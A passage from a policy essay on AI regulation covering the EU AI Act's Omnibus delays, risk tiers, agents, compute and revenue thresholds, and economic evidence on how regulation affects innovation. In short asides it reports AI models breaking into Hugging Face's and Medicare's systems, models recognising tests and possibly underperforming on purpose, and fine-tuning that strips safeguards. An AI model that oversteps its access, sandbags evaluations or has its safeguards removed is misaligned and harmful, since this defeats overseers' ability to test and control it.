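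| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in the eight sensitive areas | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox available to each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Marking of synthetic content by systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The European Parliament and Council said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Without a standard, a developer has to guess what will satisfy a regulator, and may have to redo the work when the standard is published.

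The Omnibus also made compliance easier for smaller companies. Small and medium-sized enterprises, and "small mid-caps" that have outgrown that category, can submit simplified technical documentation on a form that outside assessors must accept, and can scale their quality-management systems to their size. Small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked businesses can simplify parts of those systems further, an option that only microenterprises had before. The maximum fine for small mid-caps is also lower. For most breaches it is now €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower, so one with a turnover of €100 million could be fined at most €3 million.

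Other changes narrow the high-risk tier or reduce duplication. Software that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. AI in machinery will come mainly under the EU's machinery law, and the Commission must add equivalent safety requirements to that law. Developers that use the Article 6(3) exemption must still register, but they can provide less information.

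Some rules became stricter. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The EU's AI Office also gained stronger powers to inspect and fine the companies it supervises.

The appliedAI Institute supported the delay because it would give companies time and resources to apply the standards. The main argument against the delay is that people go without protection in the meantime. If a biased tool rejects a job applicant in early 2027, the employer may have broken discrimination law, but the tool's developer will not yet have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements.

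Another weakness is that systems already on sale when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. A ranking tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 can stay on the market without meeting the new requirements. If the tool is intended for public authorities, its developer must comply by August 2030. The exemption gives developers a reason to release products early and then avoid improving them.

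Relief for smaller companies has a different problem, because a company's size is a poor guide to the harm its product can do. Ten people could build a ranking tool that screens a million applicants. The European Parliament and Council tried to address this by requiring the same level of protection whatever the company's size. If regulators enforce that requirement, simpler forms can save companies money without making products less safe. But applicants will be less protected if regulators accept weaker evidence from a company because it is small.

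### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company test a new product under a regulator's supervision before selling it. Under the AI Act, the company and the regulator agree on a plan with safeguards and a time limit, and the plan may include tests in real-world conditions. A company that follows the plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith will not be fined for breaching the Act, although it is still liable for any damage it causes.

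Sandboxes are most useful for products near the boundary of a risk tier. Before spending €200,000 on compliance, the developer of the reformatting tool could ask a regulator whether the new labels made it high-risk. The Omnibus lets the AI Office set up an EU-level sandbox for systems it supervises, with priority for smaller companies. It also lets more developers, including makers of AI for regulated products, run real-world tests outside a sandbox.

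There is little evidence yet on how well the AI Act's sandboxes work, since member states have until August 2027 to get them running. Comparing admitted companies with similar ones that narrowly missed a place would be a fairer test than counting the admitted companies that later succeed, because regulators may admit the strongest applicants. The comparison would cover both how long the companies took to reach the market and the faults people found in their products.

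Limited capacity may reduce the benefit of sandboxes. A sandbox that admitted 20 companies a year would need about seven years to take all 142 high-risk start-ups in the German sample. Regulators could help other companies by publishing what they learn, with trade secrets removed. Otherwise, only the few companies admitted would get advice that their competitors also need.

### General-purpose systems and agents

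Sorting AI products by purpose works best when each product has only one purpose. If an employer pastes 200 job applications into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for the ten best candidates, the chatbot serves the same purpose as a tool built to rank applicants.

The risk tier of a general-purpose AI system depends largely on how its developer describes it. If the developer presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat it as high-risk, especially where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. The developer would then have high-risk duties even though most people use the product to draft emails.

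If the developer clearly excludes hiring in all its materials, the chatbot can stay out of the high-risk tier. An employer that uses it for hiring anyway may then become the provider in law, because it has changed the system's purpose. Under the Omnibus, a developer that has clearly ruled out high-risk changes doesn't have to give the new provider its technical documentation. A shop with 30 staff could be responsible for documenting a model it did not build and cannot inspect. Most small employers probably wouldn't know they had this duty, and regulators would have trouble finding them.

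Agents make the problem worse because they choose some of their own tasks. Suppose a manager tells an office agent to clear her inbox. It deletes the spam, replies to a customer, finds 40 job applications and drafts rejections for 30 of them. Within minutes its use has gone from minimal-risk to high-risk, although nobody has changed the product or asked it to assess applicants.

The draft guidelines cover part of this. The European Commission would judge an agent's linked actions as one system when they serve an intended high-risk purpose together, so a developer couldn't avoid the rules by splitting a ranking tool into several exempt parts. But the developer has to classify the system before releasing it, and the inbox agent wasn't intended for hiring. A more practical rule might require agents to recognise listed tasks and stop to ask for permission, with records that a regulator could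 check. The agent would make mistakes, and the records could expose private correspondence, but the rule would apply when the risk arose.

Intended purpose is an even poorer guide to catastrophic risk. No legitimate developer sells a model for designing biological weapons, and nobody has reported that OpenAI intended its agent to break into Australia's Medicare portal. An authority concerned with these harms would have to consider a model's capabilities as well as its purpose.

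The new EU ban on intimate images shows one way to combine the two. It covers systems intended to make such images. It also covers an ordinary image generator if users could foreseeably and repeatedly make them without significant technical changes and the developer lacks reasonable safeguards. Developers with adequate safeguards can keep selling their generators for other uses. An international rule could apply the same test to AI systems that could seriously help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Regulators would still have to decide which safeguards were adequate, and users can remove many of them from an open-weight model.

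### When countries disagree about the tier

The EU has a court that can settle what "high-risk" means in all its member states, but no court could do this for the whole world. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that one system can be low-risk in one country and high-risk in another, which leaves developers uncertain and makes them repeat assessments. They argue that this acts as a trade barrier and favours large companies over small ones. They make a case for common standards but do not measure the extra cost of these differences.

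Such a conflict could arise over the ranking tool. The EU treats it as high-risk even if a recruiter makes every final decision, but another country might regard the recruiter as an adequate safeguard and put the tool in a lower tier. A developer that wanted to sell one version everywhere would have to follow the stricter rule, so people in the second country might pay more for a precaution that their government had rejected. Maintaining separate versions would avoid this but would be expensive for a small company.

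Even countries that agree on the tier may attach different consequences to it. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, classes some uses of AI in hiring, lending, healthcare and energy as "high-impact". The class overlaps heavily with the EU's high-risk list, but the Korean law has no prohibited tier. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, or less than €20,000, while the EU's fines can reach €35 million or 7% of global turnover, as Wasi and colleagues note. A global agreement on the term "high-risk" would leave these differences in place.

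Wasi and colleagues would instead standardise the evidence, giving each AI system a machine-readable record of its measured bias, its energy use and the sources of its training data. Each regulator could apply its own limits to the same record. The closest precedent is the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, which spread through American government purchasing requirements rather than a treaty.

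This would reduce duplicate paperwork and leave governments free to disagree about hiring tools. It would do less for general-purpose systems, because a record made before release can't show that an employer later used a chatbot to rank applicants. Information about bias, energy use and data sources is also of little help in judging whether a model could assist a cyberattack. Wasi and colleagues acknowledge that a model may behave differently in new situations than it did during certification, and that large companies could shape the standards to suit themselves.

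An international authority does not need to choose the risk tier for most applications. If a government is too lax about hiring tools, the harm falls mainly on job applicants in its own country, and it can correct the rule without other countries' consent. A treaty could leave such tools to national law. The case for common rules is stronger for AI that controls a power grid shared by several countries, where one operator's failure could cut off electricity in all of them.

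## Whether thresholds on models and companies spare smaller developers

To prevent catastrophes, an authority would have to sort models and the companies that train them, because it could learn little from a product's stated purpose about what its model could do. Lawmakers can base the thresholds on training compute, a company's size or spending, or the abilities a model shows in tests.

| | Training compute | Company size or spending | Tested capability |
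|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Operations used in training | Revenue, or money spent on computing | Performance on dangerous tasks |
| Who falls under it | Anyone who trains a large enough model | Companies that earn or spend enough | Anyone whose model scores too high |
| How to evade it | Train more efficiently, or copy a stronger model | Move the work to a separate company | Test the model half-heartedly |
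| When the regulator can know | Before training | Usually before training | After training, sometimes after release |

A developer can work out its training compute from the chips it used and how long they ran, but outsiders often can't. When a company keeps these details secret, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large models, may estimate the compute from benchmark scores. For models whose compute was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch estimated 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴. A regulator would therefore need the developer's records.

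Revenue is easier to check and shows which companies can afford an audit, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous their models are. A start-up that has raised $2 billion but has no revenue could afford to train a frontier model. A spending threshold would cover that start-up, but it would miss more models each year as computing became cheaper.

Tested capability is the closest measure of what the authority wants to know, but a start-up would have to pay for tests just to learn that it was exempt. The results also depend on the tester's effort, since an AI agent's performance can change with the amount spent on running it. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reports in its *Notes* that recent models are increasingly able to tell tests of alignment from tests of ability, often because they notice that the setting looks fake. A model that recognised a test of ability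 could deliberately do badly on it, although this finding doesn't show that any model has.

### The lines now in law

The EU's AI Act has two levels of duties for general-purpose models. At the first level, providers must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. Gomes notes that the European Commission's guidelines use 10²³ FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, if it can generate language, images or video.

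The second level covers models with "systemic risk". Their providers must also run adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Open-source developers lose their exemption at this level. A model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have such capabilities, though its provider can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

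The EU AI Act regulates models according to their capability and uses training compute as a proxy for it. The proxy becomes less accurate as the most advanced models improve while the compute threshold stays the same. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the version in force since July 2026 still sets it at 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

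Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets thresholds for both training compute and company revenue. Its lighter duties apply to any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These developers must publish a report on each new frontier model and normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Only a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous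 year, must also publish a safety framework and follow it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also sets its threshold at $500 million in revenue and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The bill the legislature passed in 2025 had instead set the threshold at $100 million in spending on computing for frontier models. Illinois's SB 315 is similar to the other two laws and takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will also require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

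Five invented developers show how differently the European and Californian rules work:

| Developer | AI Act | California |
|---|---|---|
| Company with $20 billion in revenue, model at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Systemic-risk duties | All duties |
| Start-up with $50 million in revenue, model at 2 × 10²⁶ | Systemic-risk duties | Lighter duties |
| Start-up with an ordinary chatbot model at 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Systemic-risk duties, unless it rebuts the presumption | None |
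| Small laboratory with a dangerous general-purpose model at 4 × 10²⁴ | Basic duties, unless the Commission designates the model | None |
| Ten-person firm making small changes to an open-weight frontier model | None as a model provider | None |

California's law spares small companies more reliably than the AI Act does, because its heaviest duties apply only to developers that cross both the model threshold and the company threshold. But it has no equivalent of the Commission's power to designate the small laboratory's model. The AI Act can cover that laboratory if someone notices the danger and alerts the Commission.

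The last row follows from the Commission's guidelines. A company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. This protects almost every start-up that adapts an existing model.

### Models that stay inside the company

California's law applies once a developer begins training a frontier model, whereas the AI Act's duties depend mostly on the model reaching the market. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face. OpenAI later reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers internal-only models.

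The case for exempting a model that never leaves the company rests on Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. The article exempts research, testing and development that take place before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. A model kept inside the company could remain in that stage indefinitely. Article 2(6) also exempts models that developers build and put into service only for scientific research and development.

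Andrš argues that companies can't assume the Act exempts what they keep in-house. One reason to agree is that Article 2(8) does not exclude testing in real-world conditions from the Act. A company could reply that its test was simulated and the model got out by accident. The Act also counts a system as in service when a developer supplies it for its own use in the EU. That could cover a model that engineers in Paris use every day to write the company's products, but is less likely to cover an experiment in California. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use, although this may apply only to models they eventually sell.

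The wider reading is therefore stronger for a model that staff use routinely than for one still being tested. A treaty could avoid the dispute by applying its duties as soon as a training run crosses the threshold. Large developers in California must already report to the state on catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. An international rule like this would place no burden on small developers as long as their models stayed below the threshold.

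### How many models will cross the lines

A threshold that covers ten models today may cover a hundred in a few years. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models developers will release above several thresholds. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first two forecast columns are running totals, while the last counts only models released that year.

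| Year | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | At least a tenth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

They assumed that the computing power available for AI would grow about fourfold a year, and that training released models would take 40% of it at first and 30% from 2027. They then divided the training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. When they tested the method on 2020 to 2023, the true counts all fell within its 90% intervals. This test is weak because they had used data from the same years to build the method.

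The number of regulated models could be lower or higher than the forecasts. The EU would not regulate a model available only in China, for example. But Kumar and Manning left out companies that modify existing models, and their database misses many lesser-known models.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and reached similar results. It forecast about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. For 2030, the median forecast was 235 models, with 61 in the conservative scenario and 528 in the aggressive one.

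Counts of models above a compute threshold are uncertain. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP. Another 22 were probably below that threshold, but Epoch could not rule them out. It had no numerical compute estimate for some of the 33, such as OpenAI's o3.

If Kumar and Manning's median forecast were right and the Commission's evaluation unit kept 36 staff, the unit would have more than four models above the EU threshold per staff member by the end of 2028. Some will be obsolete by then, and one company may have trained several of them. But the unit would still have to evaluate the most dangerous models while handling paperwork for many that were far from the frontier.

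### Dangerous abilities below the line

A fixed threshold would also miss a growing number of dangerous models. At the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. An ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would therefore need less than the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP after just over two years, and about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP after three.

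The cost would fall even faster. If the original run cost $100 million, the more efficient one would cost $3.7 million at the same prices. If hardware also became 30% cheaper each year, the cost would be about $1.3 million. Many start-ups could afford that, and a criminal group might too.

The rate of improvement is uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training 12 times more efficient and better model designs had made it 3.7 times more efficient. If those gains multiply, training became about 44 times more efficient over six years, or 1.9 times each year. At that rate, the compute needed for the ability in the example would take more than three and a half years to fall below 10²⁵ FLOP. But their largest runs used only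 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-millionth of the compute in the example. They also studied only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

Recent results from OpenAI suggest that progress may not be steady either. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the company's figures for 13 models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case code from OpenAI's own codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, but by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

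Part of this may be a one-off improvement. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. This is plausible, so a regulator shouldn't project the 2026 rate far into the future. The cause also matters for the compute threshold, because if the gains came from more efficient training, models below the threshold will gain dangerous abilities sooner, while if they came from larger training runs, more models will cross it.

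Developers can also improve a model after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for good answers. Both the AI Act and SB 53 count compute used for reinforcement learning as training compute.

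Neither threshold counts the compute a model uses to reason while answering a question. A customer who lets a model think for an hour instead of a minute may get much better results with the same training compute. A regulator would therefore have to test models with as much thinking time as a determined user could buy. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures sped up at about the time developers began using more reinforcement learning and more compute for reasoning. Because these changes came together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

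Some researchers want to use pretraining loss as a limit. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes it as a shared measure for companies. Each company would promise not to go below an agreed loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss has an advantage over compute because more efficient training lowers it, so a developer couldn't avoid the limit by finding a better method.

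But loss does not capture the gap between GPT-4o and o3. Anthropic's Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica reports another of Anthropic's concerns, that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that loss is also hard to compare between companies, because the score depends on the data and on how each model divides text into fragments. Loss would work better as a warning of rapid progress inside one company than as an international threshold.

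Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, is another way to stay below a compute threshold. The second developer benefits from the first one's spending, so its own training run can be much smaller. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). One remedy, in New York's 2025 bill, was to treat a distilled copy of a frontier model as a frontier model too if the computing for the copy cost more than $5 million. However, a regulator may struggle to prove where a company got its training data.

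Open-weight models spread abilities even more widely. In January 2025, only four months after OpenAI showed its first reasoning model, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that it said rivalled leading closed systems. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which had taken about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, less than a third of the EU's threshold. In late 2026, the best open-weight models were still only months behind the best closed ones.

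When an open-weight model catches up, people can adapt it with very little compute. Gomes cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. Suppose a developer trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, and someone else removes its safeguards with 50 examples of 1,000 tokens each. That modification would use about a hundred-millionth of the compute needed to reach the Commission's one-third line. The line spares start-ups needless duties, but the person who removes the safeguards also falls below it. A line low enough to cover that person would also cover honest start-ups, which use more compute for ordinary changes. The authority would have to test the original model, without its safeguards, before the developer released the weights.

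### Ordinary models above the line

Growing budgets cause the opposite error. If a regional company trains a chatbot with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026 and doubles the compute each year, its 2029 model will use 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the company will have systemic-risk duties in the EU. If the largest training run grows 4.5-fold a year from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, it will reach about 4.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP by 2029. The company will then be using about 1/2,800 as much compute as the largest run, down from 1/250 in 2026, so it will take on the extra duties even though it has fallen further behind the frontier.

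This has already started to happen. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company that used the same amount today would exceed the EU threshold, although much stronger models are widely available. The company could argue that its model no longer matches the most advanced ones, but it would need lawyers and test results to do so.

The two errors can occur together. In 2029 the regional company's harmless chatbot would be above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, while a dangerous model trained with 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be below it. Raising the threshold would spare the company but exempt a larger number of dangerous models. Lowering it would cover more of those models but also more harmless ones.

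### Moving and combining the lines

A growing caseload is the main reason to raise the threshold. Epoch AI suggests that compute thresholds for monitoring may need to rise as more developers reach them. A regulator could make the threshold rise automatically by setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning's median estimate is that this rule would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which would make staffing much easier to plan. They suggest that a regulator could fix the threshold for three months at a time, so that developers would know which threshold applied to them.

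A relative line also has weaknesses. If the largest run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the line would be at 5 × 10²⁵. A single company that trained a model with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would raise the line tenfold and free most of its rivals from the rules, even though their new models would be no safer. The regulator would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret. A relative line suits dangers that come from being first, such as unexpected new abilities. It works poorly for biological weapons because, like Belfield's rising threshold, it would stop covering models that were still dangerous.

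Lowering the threshold to keep up with efficiency gains would catch more of those models, but it would also quickly increase the number of developers with duties. In spring 2025 there were about 30 known models above 10²⁵ FLOP and at least 324 that were probably above 10²³. Requiring full audits for all of them would burden the companies that a threshold is meant to spare. A lower threshold is therefore reasonable only if the duties just above it are light, such as sending the regulator a short form.

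The measures work better in sequence. The authority could use compute to choose which models get a short screening test, then use the results to choose which need a full evaluation. Suppose 165 models are above 10²⁵ FLOP. At the $8 million per model assumed earlier, evaluating all of them would cost $1.32 billion. If a screening test cost $100,000 and 30 models did badly enough to need the full evaluation, the total would be about $257 million. The developers of the other 135 models would lose a few days instead of paying for a full evaluation.

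The authority could charge large companies the full cost of testing their models and test small developers' models for free. At $100,000 each, 100 free tests a year would cost $10 million. A start-up with a dangerous model would still have to make it safe. California instead uses revenue to excuse smaller developers from some safety duties, which is reasonable for paperwork but risky for a model that fails a screening test.

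Any such system would need a way to reach models below the compute threshold. The AI Act's power of designation is a good precedent, because it lets the regulator cover an exceptional model without lowering the threshold for everyone. But a regulator could abuse this power by using it against a company that had annoyed a powerful rival. An authority could reduce that risk by publishing the test results that justified the designation, with hazardous details removed, and by allowing the developer a quick appeal.

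Thresholds should have expiry dates. From 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but the legislature has to make any change. The Commission can amend the EU threshold itself, subject to objections from the European Parliament and the Council, but it has not done so even though the number of models above the threshold has multiplied. If a threshold lapsed after two years unless the authority renewed it with new evidence, an outdated one would no longer stay in force by default. A lapse could leave dangerous models uncovered, however, so the duty to report serious incidents should continue while the authority decides on a new threshold.

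## How much safety rules slow innovation

Wherever an authority sets its thresholds, the effect on innovation depends on how developers respond to the duties that apply above them. A developer may abandon a product, release it later or build something else. Users lose most when a product is abandoned, although a long delay can be nearly as bad. Economists have measured these responses in industries where governments changed the rules years ago.

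### Medical devices in lower risk classes

American medical devices provide the closest test of risk tiers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts them into three classes:

| Class | Usual requirement before sale | Average cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| I (low risk) | Register the factory | Small |
| II (moderate risk) | Show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale | $24 million and a ten-month delay |
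| III (high risk) | Win approval with clinical evidence | $75 million |

The dollar figures come from a survey of 204 mostly young companies, so they are rough.

As evidence about a type of device accumulates, the FDA can move it to a lower class. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) examined 12 types that moved from Class III to Class II and 56 that moved from Class II to Class I, and compared them with similar types that stayed in their class or moved only years later. Both groups had followed similar trends for a decade beforehand, which makes it more likely that the new classification caused the differences that followed.

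| | Class III to Class II | Class II to Class I |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Patents and new devices up 140% to 337%, depending on the comparison | Patents up 62%, though chance could explain this in the preferred comparison |
| First-time companies | Up 600% in FDA submissions | Up 72% in patent records |
| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious harm | No consistent change, but a possible rise in hospital admissions | Hospital admissions down 61% to 71%, deaths possibly down 40% to 70% |

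Some of these percentages start from very small numbers. The 600% increase means that a type of device that used to attract one new company every ten years attracted seven. The price result covers only the 15 types that Rogers could match to particular procedures, and the fall was about 14% when professional medical coders did the matching.

Still, moving devices out of Class III had a large effect, and the timing helps to separate delayed products from lost ones. Submissions of new devices jumped as soon as the rules changed. Rogers thinks many of these products already existed, and that companies had been selling them only in Europe or holding them back because of the cost of approval. If so, the old rules had delayed American patients' access to them. Patents rose gradually over several years, as one would expect if companies were starting research that the old rules had made unprofitable.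 Those inventions would otherwise have been lost, at least for a long time. Rogers found no effect on similar types of device, so inventors do not seem to have simply switched from working on those.

The safety results are harder to interpret. Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution reviewed an earlier version in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"* and described the Class III results on harm as mixed and somewhat noisy. Those results do not show that the lighter rules were safe. The improvement after devices moved to Class I is clearer, but Rogers attributes it mainly to the courts. In the 1990s, a company whose Class II device injured someone could often defend itself by saying that the FDA had cleared the device. Companies lost that defence when their devices moved to Class I, which gave them more reason to prevent injuries.

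Two other results support this explanation. Safety improved more at large companies, which have assets that injured patients can claim, than at small ones, which can go bankrupt instead of paying. When the FDA moved another group of devices to Class I in 2015, after companies had already lost the legal defence, safety did not change. A government that removes a safety rule without making companies liable for harm should therefore not expect the same improvement. Rogers suggests requiring small companies to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check their safety.

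The effect on safety also depended on the technology's age. Rogers estimates that moving a type of device out of Class III to a lower class stops increasing the share of serious incidents once the type is about 30 years old. More than 80% of current Class III types are older than that. For moves out of Class II, the estimated age is about 63. These ages are rough guides, because when Rogers measured safety by the number of serious incidents instead, the relationship with age in the Class II group was too weak to distinguish from chance.

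The FDA also chose to move devices with better safety records than others in their class. The results are therefore good evidence for relaxing the rules on established products that have proved fairly safe, but much weaker evidence for doing so on a new kind of product whose faults nobody has discovered yet.

### The delay for the first applicant

*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first company to seek approval for a new kind of high-risk device waited 7.2 months (34%) longer than the companies that followed. This implies a wait of about 28 months for the first company and 21 for a later one. Stern estimated that a delay of this length adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing such a device to market.

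Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745*, a review of European rules for medical software, explains that Stern distinguished uncertainty about how a product works from uncertainty about what an application should contain, which arises when the regulator has not published guidance. If the second kind causes most of the delay, a regulator can shorten the wait by publishing guidance, without lowering its standards.

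The pioneer's delay can also discourage companies from going first. While the pioneer spends seven extra months working out with the regulator what evidence is needed, its rivals can wait and copy the answer. An AI authority could reduce this disadvantage by publishing its test methods before the first application arrives. If it has no methods yet for a new danger, it could pay part of the first applicant's testing costs in return for sharing what they both learn.

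### Apps after the EU's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gave people in the EU more control over their personal data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number of available apps fell by about a third between late 2017 and the end of 2018, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47%.

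Most of the apps that disappeared were little used, and together they had about 3.3% of the market. The apps that developers never launched may have been a bigger loss. Developers are bad at predicting which apps will succeed, so a rule that discourages half of all launches can also prevent nearly half of the successes. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%. Janßen and colleagues used a model of how users choose between apps to estimate that the long-run loss of new apps would reduce the benefit to consumers by 32%.

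That estimate depends on the GDPR having caused the whole decline, and Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, give good reasons to doubt that it did. Google began its first major purge of outdated apps at about the same time. On one day in March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect, Google Play lost more than 116,000 apps. Apple's store, subject to the same law, lost about a tenth of its apps in the period after the law took effect, much as it had before. Europe also produced less than 18% of Google Play's revenue, so it would be surprising if a European law had removed a third of its apps.

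Janßen and colleagues had no unaffected group for comparison, because the GDPR also applies to foreign developers with European users. About 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared in the following year, but so did 38% to 50% of apps from six countries outside the EU. Apps that asked for sensitive data were about twice as likely to disappear quickly as other apps. The GDPR could explain this, but so could Google's purge of apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy.

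The fall in new apps is better evidence, because launches also fell by about half on Apple's store. Even there, the decline began in 2017, and it is hard to separate the effect of developers preparing for the law from that of an already crowded market. A survey of 650 German developers provides direct evidence. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. These answers show that the law eliminated some products, but they aren't enough to confirm a loss of a third.

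The GDPR also changed what developers built, as lawmakers intended. The share of new apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission fell from about 50% to 44%, although part of the drop continued an existing trend. An app that no longer collects users' contacts may be better for them even if it earns less from advertising, but a count of apps doesn't measure that improvement.

### French companies near the 50-employee line

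French companies with at least 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen (2023) used this threshold to study the effects of regulation, counting the patents of about 182,000 companies from 1994 to 2007. Larger companies were generally more likely to have a patent, but the share with one dropped suddenly just below 50 employees. When demand rose in their export markets, most companies invented more, but those just below the threshold responded much less.

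A sharp line has this effect because even a small step across it raises costs for the whole company. Aghion and colleagues estimate that the French duties are equivalent to a 2.6% tax on profit. Suppose a company has 13 products that each earn €100,000 a year, and adding a fourteenth would take it past 50 employees. The new product would also earn €100,000, but the company would then owe 2.6% of its total profit of €1.4 million, or €36,400. It would keep €63,600 of the gain, while a company already above the line would keep €97,400 from the same product. The smaller company may reasonably decide that the invention isn't worth the effort.

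They calculated that the rules reduced innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. This figure comes from a model, and the rules concern employment, not product safety. The rules reduced the number of incremental inventions but not radical ones. Companies that were going to cross the threshold anyway had a reason to try for something big enough to justify the cost. The rules also shifted research towards labour-saving machines.

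AI thresholds could produce similar behaviour. A company with $495 million in revenue might delay a new product to stay below the $500 million threshold in California and New York. A developer might stop a training run at 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to avoid California's duties above 10²⁶. Users would lose little, since the model would be almost as capable. However, a developer that decided to cross the threshold might train a much larger model than planned to justify the compliance cost, which could work against the rule's safety purpose.

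Phasing in the duties would make the penalty for growing smaller at each threshold, though there would be more thresholds to administer. For example, a company might have to report incidents at the first threshold and pay for an outside audit only at a much higher one.

### When rules help invention

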